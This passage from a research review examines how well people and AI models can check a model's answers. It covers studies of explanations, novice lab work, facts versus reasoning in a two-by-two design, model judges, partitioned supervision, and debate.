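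In that group, people agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. Their overall accuracy should therefore have been about

$$0.6 \times 0.892 + 0.4 \times 0.475 \approx 0.73$$

People could also have reached 73% by the same rule, answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, if they knew about a third of the answers. But the other three groups could have used that rule too, and they didn't beat the model, so the explanations probably made the difference.

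LSAT questions mostly test reasoning about a short text and need little outside knowledge. An explanation therefore mainly supplies reasoning, and readers can check each step against the text, as people could on QuALITY. This may be why the explanations helped people notice wrong answers, whereas GPT-4's reasoning on law and surgery seems to have made people more confident in wrong answers. Even so, people in the LSAT experiment failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes. The experiment was also probably small, since its statistics imply about 80 people in total.

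### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people carry out practical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the web alone or the web and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group. Participants then worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without guidance from staff.

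The main measure was whether a person completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the web (6.6%). Because so few succeeded, the confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. Models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. The researchers had planned the trial expecting 18.8% to succeed with the web alone and 40.4% with models.

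Measures of partial progress were more favourable to the models. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Laboratory work requires manual skill, which the question-answering studies didn't, so a person may know exactly what to do and why and still be unable to do it. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone perform a technique teaches things that a written explanation can't. Because success in the trial also depended on manual skill, it is not good evidence about whether people can judge a model's answers, and its low success rates don't contradict the large gains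 on Zhang and colleagues' written questions.

Some of the problems did involve judging a model's answers. On one task, the models often gave incorrect technical details. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to recognise an incorrect or incomplete response, or to know what to ask next. Consulting the models more didn't seem to solve this, since heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed in the one task with enough successes to analyse.

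On the same task, people with only the web were more likely to succeed if they scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning (odds ratio 1.95). If models had been doing the reasoning for people, this ability should have mattered less in the group that had them, but the odds ratio there was almost the same (1.84). The result gives no sign that the models made up for weaker reasoning. However, both estimates are imprecise, and solving puzzles with shapes may have little to do with the reasoning that laboratory work requires.

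## Experiments that supply facts and reasoning separately

The strong models gave novices facts and reasoning in the same replies. An experimenter could separate the two by randomly assigning participants to four groups that judge the same answers. One group would get no help, one the relevant facts, one a worked argument that leaves those facts out, and one both the facts and the argument.

None of the experiments covered here tested people in all four conditions. Several included two or three of the conditions, usually with AI models as the evaluators, and one included something close to all four, with models that answered the questions themselves.

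### Two gains and an interaction

Let $N$, $F$, $R$ and $B$ be the accuracy of the groups that get neither aid, the facts, the reasoning and both. Then

$$\text{gain from facts} = F - N$$

$$\text{gain from reasoning} = R - N$$

$$\text{interaction} = B - F - R + N$$

The interaction is the extra accuracy that evaluators get from having both aids, beyond what the two separate gains add up to. Here is an invented set of results:

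| | No argument | Worked argument without the facts |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | 35% | 40% |
| Relevant facts | 45% | 75% |

Facts alone add 10 points, and the argument alone adds 5. If these gains added up, the group with both would score 50%. It scores 75%, so the interaction is 25 points, and most of the 40-point gap closes only when evaluators have both aids. An experimenter who had tested each aid only by itself would have concluded that neither mattered much.

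If the aids never turn a correct verdict into a wrong one, the interaction is the share of verdicts that need both aids minus the share that either aid alone would correct. Ruth lacks only the fact about ions, so she would be right with the facts or with both aids. She adds equally to $F$ and $B$, which cancel, as do Tom's equal additions to $R$ and $B$. Someone who lacks both the fact and the reasoning would be right only with both aids, so she raises the interaction. Someone who knows about the ions and can multiply, but doesn't think to do so until either the fact or the method reminds her, adds to $F$, $R$ and $B$, so she lowers it.

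An interaction near zero therefore doesn't show that few people need both aids. Everyone might be like Ruth or Tom, or 20% might need both aids while another 20% would be right with either one.

The interaction is also hard to measure precisely, because it combines the errors of four averages. With 100 independent verdicts per group, the 25-point interaction in the example would have a standard error of about 9.5 points, and 400 per group would halve that. Recchia and colleagues collected about 5,000 verdicts in their web experiment, so collecting 1,600 is realistic, though verdicts from the same person aren't independent.

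### Keeping the facts out of the argument

The hardest condition to create is the one that gives people the argument without the facts. From the instruction "Multiply each concentration by the number of particles per unit", Ruth learns that the number of particles matters, but not how many calcium chloride yields. With web access she could look that up, so the experimenter would have to rule out searching to keep this group from getting the facts as well.

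Supplying a fact can also supply part of the reasoning. From everything a chemist knows about calcium chloride, the experimenter has picked the one fact that decides the question, and that choice is a large hint. The experimenter can reduce this hint by mixing the deciding fact with true but irrelevant ones, such as that calcium chloride absorbs moisture from the air. The evaluator then has to work out which fact matters, and doing so is part of the reasoning. Both versions are legitimate, but they would produce different gains from supplying facts.

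Another problem arises when the model's answer is wrong, because an evaluator given a complete argument for the correct answer would know to reject the model's. The argument therefore has to stop before the conclusion and leave the evaluator to apply the reasoning to the model's answer.

The Google DeepMind experiment with paid raters came fairly close to this design. Raters with no help correspond to $N$, and raters who were given quotations correspond to $F$. Those who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict don't correspond to $B$, because they could follow the verdict without using the reasoning.

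### Judges with passages, and judges with the answer

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested AI models as judges of 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells, which are made from a particular class of crystal. The answers came from six systems built on one small model, and only 20.4% were correct. The researchers could compute the right answer to each of the 755 questions from a database of 45,441 experimental devices without relying on anyone's opinion.

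The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model, and two small models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. Each judged the answers with no help ($N$), with material the answering system had retrieved (an attempt at $F$), and with the correct answer. The last condition is outside the four cells because it replaces both the facts and the reasoning, so the judge only has to compare two answers. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

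| Judge | Help | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.56 |
| | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.58 |
| | Correct answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.09 |
| | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.23 |
| | Correct answer | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.11 |
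| | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 0.25 |
| | Correct answer | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.62 |

Retrieved material made almost no difference to Claude, but it often didn't contain the relevant facts, so this result doesn't show that Claude was missing reasoning. Many questions asked for something like the median efficiency of a large group of devices, and the judge got at most eight passages. As in the magnesium sulphate problem, the experimenter supplied some facts but not the one that settles the question.

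One of the six answering systems could query the database, and for its answers the judge saw the queries and up to 50 rows of results. A query shows how the system reached its answer, so this help was more like step-by-step reasoning that the judge could check. Claude noticed, for example, that some queries computed a mean when the question asked for a median. It accepted 26.0% of this system's wrong answers, down from 46.6% with no help. But the accuracy figures that Han and colleagues report for this system imply that Claude also rejected more right answers, about 24% compared with 16% before, so its share of correct verdicts rose only from about 70% to 75%.

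The small judges made many mistakes even when they were given the correct answer. Qwen3-14B rejected one in six correct answers when it only had to compare two answers under a stated tolerance. It had every fact it needed, so these errors came from faulty reasoning or reading.

Few fields have a database for checking answers, so most reference answers have to come from people. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2026) released the human labels behind *No Free Labels*, a paper on the limits of model judges that lack human grounding. People marked models' responses, many of them about finance, as "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". One response in a conversation about deferred tax received one "correct" and two "not sure". If a judge relies on a human reference answer, its verdicts will be uncertain in the same way.

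### The same model with poorly and well chosen facts

Two studies gave facts to the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on GPQA. Both compare $N$ with $F$, though the model answered the questions rather than judging someone else's answers. The studies chose the facts in very different ways and found very different gains.

Lyu and colleagues retrieved passages that resembled the question. With ten passages, the model's accuracy on all 448 questions rose from 29.9% to 32.4%. When the model also rated the passages for helpfulness and kept the best, its overall accuracy was about 36%, as calculated from its scores by subject.

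In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, work through each question. They then had it extract general facts, definitions and mechanisms from its reasoning, leaving out anything that referred to the question itself. Llama's accuracy rose from 28.1% to 43.6% when these facts preceded the question.

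Retrieving facts by resemblance added between two and six points, while facts chosen by a strong reasoner added 15. The two set-ups differed in other ways, but the most likely explanation is that finding the right facts was the main difficulty. Ruth had the same problem when she read about freezing points and missed the passage on ions.

Another result from Lyu and colleagues supports this. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam questions in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the model scored 39.8% unaided and 53.1% with ordinary retrieval. The researchers then retrieved 100 passages per question and kept the three that most increased the model's probability of giving the correct answer. Accuracy rose to 63.1%, above the 57.8% that Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, scored unaided. So the collection already contained helpful passages. The 63.1% is probably too high an estimate of their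 benefit, though, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose passages, and such a selection will include some that push the model towards the right option without giving it a sound reason. Lyu and colleagues didn't report this test for GPQA.

Retrieved passages lowered the larger Llama model's GPQA scores from 64.2% to 62.0% in physics, from 78.2% to 73.1% in biology and from 50.8% to 45.4% in chemistry. Its training may already have covered most of what the passages contained, and the rest may have been a distraction. But retrieval from the same collection helped another strong model, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, whose score on GPQA Diamond rose from 58.1% to 63.1%.

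### All four cells, with models answering questions

Li and colleagues also trained their models on worked solutions to maths and science problems, which made them better at long reasoning. Testing the original and trained models with and without DeepSeek-R1's facts gives four cells. In the cells without those facts, the models received facts taken from their own reasoning. These are the GPQA results for the models trained on both kinds of problem:

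| Model | Neither | Facts | Reasoning training | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 47.2% | 40.8% | 54.5% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1% | 43.6% | 39.4% | 54.7% | 0.8 |

Facts added 13 to 15 points, training added 7 to 10, and the interactions were very small. Models trained only on maths or only on science gave similar results, with interactions on GPQA between −2.1 and 3.1 points. On MMLU-Pro, all six interactions were negative, between −2.8 and −4.9 points. These models therefore look very different from the invented evaluators, who needed both aids to make much progress.

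Qwen's 34.2% is about the same as the 34% that human non-experts scored on GPQA with the web. This doesn't show that the right facts would raise people to 47% too, because the same score can have different causes. The people had trained in other fields, while Qwen is a small model that reasons poorly about chemistry despite having a great deal of it in its training data.

The experimenters also didn't supply an argument in the reasoning cells. They trained the model instead, which is like sending Tom on a course rather than showing him the calculation. The science solutions may also have taught the models some facts. Models trained only on maths avoid most of this problem, and they still gained five points (Qwen) and seven points (Llama) on GPQA.

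Supplying facts can help even when a model has already learned most of them. Li and colleagues took facts from the reasoning of the maths-trained Qwen model and gave them to the original model, whose score on MMLU-Pro rose from 59.0% to 63.7%. But when they tested both models on those facts, the original did as well as the trained one (82.5% and 81.5%). The original model had apparently learned most of the facts but didn't recall them when it needed them.

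People can also fail to recall a fact they know. The two-by-two design would count this as a missing fact, because telling them the fact corrects the error. A quiz could distinguish people who never knew the fact from people who failed to recall it. The quiz should come after they give their verdict, since an earlier one would remind them of the fact.

### Questions on which a model needs more reasoning

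If an evaluator gets a question wrong and then right without receiving new information, it didn't need anyone to supply a missing fact. Li and colleagues used this idea to separate science questions that depend mostly on recall from those that need more reasoning. They started with SciReas, a collection of 15,567 questions they drew from ten existing benchmarks. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, each answered the questions once with a small allowance for reasoning and once with a large one. The 1,260 questions that either model got wrong with the small allowance and right with the large one became SciReas-Pro.

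One of the selected questions requires the solver to work out how much oxygen 49 grams of potassium chlorate releases, identify aluminium from a description, and convert between masses and numbers of atoms. One of the excluded questions is which of four molecules has a certain kind of symmetry. Someone who knows the molecules can check them one by one.

Some questions will have entered SciReas-Pro by luck. A model that guesses on a four-option question in both settings has a 3/4 × 1/4 chance, or about 19%, of being wrong in the first and right in the second. Models that weren't used to select the questions provide better evidence. The gap between GPT-5's scores with high and low reasoning effort was 3.0 points on the whole collection and 12.2 on SciReas-Pro. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap grew from 0.4 to 2.3. Human reviewers also attributed 90% of a sample of wrong answers to insufficient reasoning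 rather than missing knowledge.

So models can have a reasoning gap even on questions where they already have the facts. It is less clear how much of that gap is inference in Tom's sense, because longer reasoning also helps a model recall facts, as the experiment with the maths-trained model suggests. The division between knowledge and reasoning is also specific to these models. For a chemistry student who has never heard of potassium chlorate, the first question would also test knowledge.

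### Ruling options out

An evaluator who can't tell which answer is right may still know that one of them is wrong. A cardiologist, for example, might be unable to diagnose a patient but confident that the problem isn't the heart. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose using such partial knowledge to measure a model's accuracy.

Suppose that each question has $K$ options and that each option belongs to a different specialist. For each question, the researcher picks one of the specialists at random and asks only whether her option is the answer. If she says no, she has ruled out one wrong option, and it is equally likely to be any of the $K-1$ wrong ones. A model that answers correctly will never have chosen the ruled-out option. A model that answers wrongly will have chosen it with probability $1/(K-1)$. So if $q$ is the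 share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is

$$A = 1 - (K-1)(1-q)$$

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time answers correctly about 70% of the time, so researchers can estimate its accuracy without knowing the answer to any question.

The method needs $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many labels as ordinary marking. That is nearly four times as many for the model above, and it would be more than 12 times with ten options. The method also depends on the specialists being reliable. If 2% of the options they ruled out were correct, the estimate for this model would fall from 70% to about 66%.

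Yin and colleagues estimate a model's average accuracy, which is easier than the evaluator's task of checking a particular answer. With four options, a randomly chosen specialist would expose only one in three wrong answers, so the evaluator would do better to ask a specialist in the answer's field. This works for a diagnosis within cardiology but less well for a long argument that draws on several fields, because each specialist might approve her own part and nobody would check how the parts fit together.

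Partial knowledge also affects how to interpret results from the two-by-two design. On a four-option question, a fact that rules out one wrong option raises a guesser's chance of being right from 25% to 33%. The group that gets the facts could therefore gain eight percentage points without anyone working out an answer.

### Can weak models stand in for people?

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use weak models instead. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to 507 people recruited online and to eight models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2.

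The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair of statements was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported exploratory research. Each judge chose between the two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each over three turns of up to 100 words, and then chose again. About half of the people in each condition began with the wrong general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

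| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes were statistically significant for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma, but not for Claude Sonnet. The title is a little too strong, since at least one model improved. But someone using a model to predict how people would respond could have predicted a gain, a loss or almost no change, depending on the model.

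The human result is also uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and 53 right answers out of 92 is not significantly better than chance. This group's initial accuracy was also unusually low. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others, and they improved by 11 and 4 percentage points. Pooling all three groups gives a rise from about 48% to 59%, which is probably a better estimate of how much the debates helped.

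People and models responded more similarly to consultancy, in which they could question a single adviser. People's accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%, and Claude Sonnet's fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information and least when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. Most of the people had probably never read about US policy on supersonic aircraft, so the debate supplied missing facts. The models had probably read about it in training, which would explain why they started at around 85%. If this is right, people and models differed mainly because they started with different knowledge, and the results don't show that people are better at following arguments.

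Earlier work on debate is consistent with this explanation. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave model judges little benefit over answering directly when they had the same information as the debaters, and could lower their accuracy when the judges were much weaker than the debaters.

To make the models more like people who were wrong, Carro and colleagues told some of them to hold the false general belief. Claude Sonnet's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. But telling a model to believe something false doesn't remove what it learned in training. The prompt also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so the results partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

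Running one model many times is also a poor substitute for a group of people. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With the same method, accuracy for three copies of Claude Sonnet rose from 52.5% to 55.3%, and seven copies did no better after the debate than before. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes those mistakes hard to outvote. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of panels of copies. The judges on the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the benefit might not come from the mix of models.

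A model can lack a fact if the question depends on something it has never seen, such as an unpublished story that only the debaters can read. Hiding a text imitates a missing fact better than telling the model to believe something false. Missing reasoning is harder to imitate. Qwen3-14B couldn't reliably compare an answer with the correct one, which few adults would find difficult, so a model that reasons badly may not fail where a person would. Before using such a model in place of Tom, a researcher would have to give people and the model the same facts and the same worked steps, and check that each aid helps both on the same questions.
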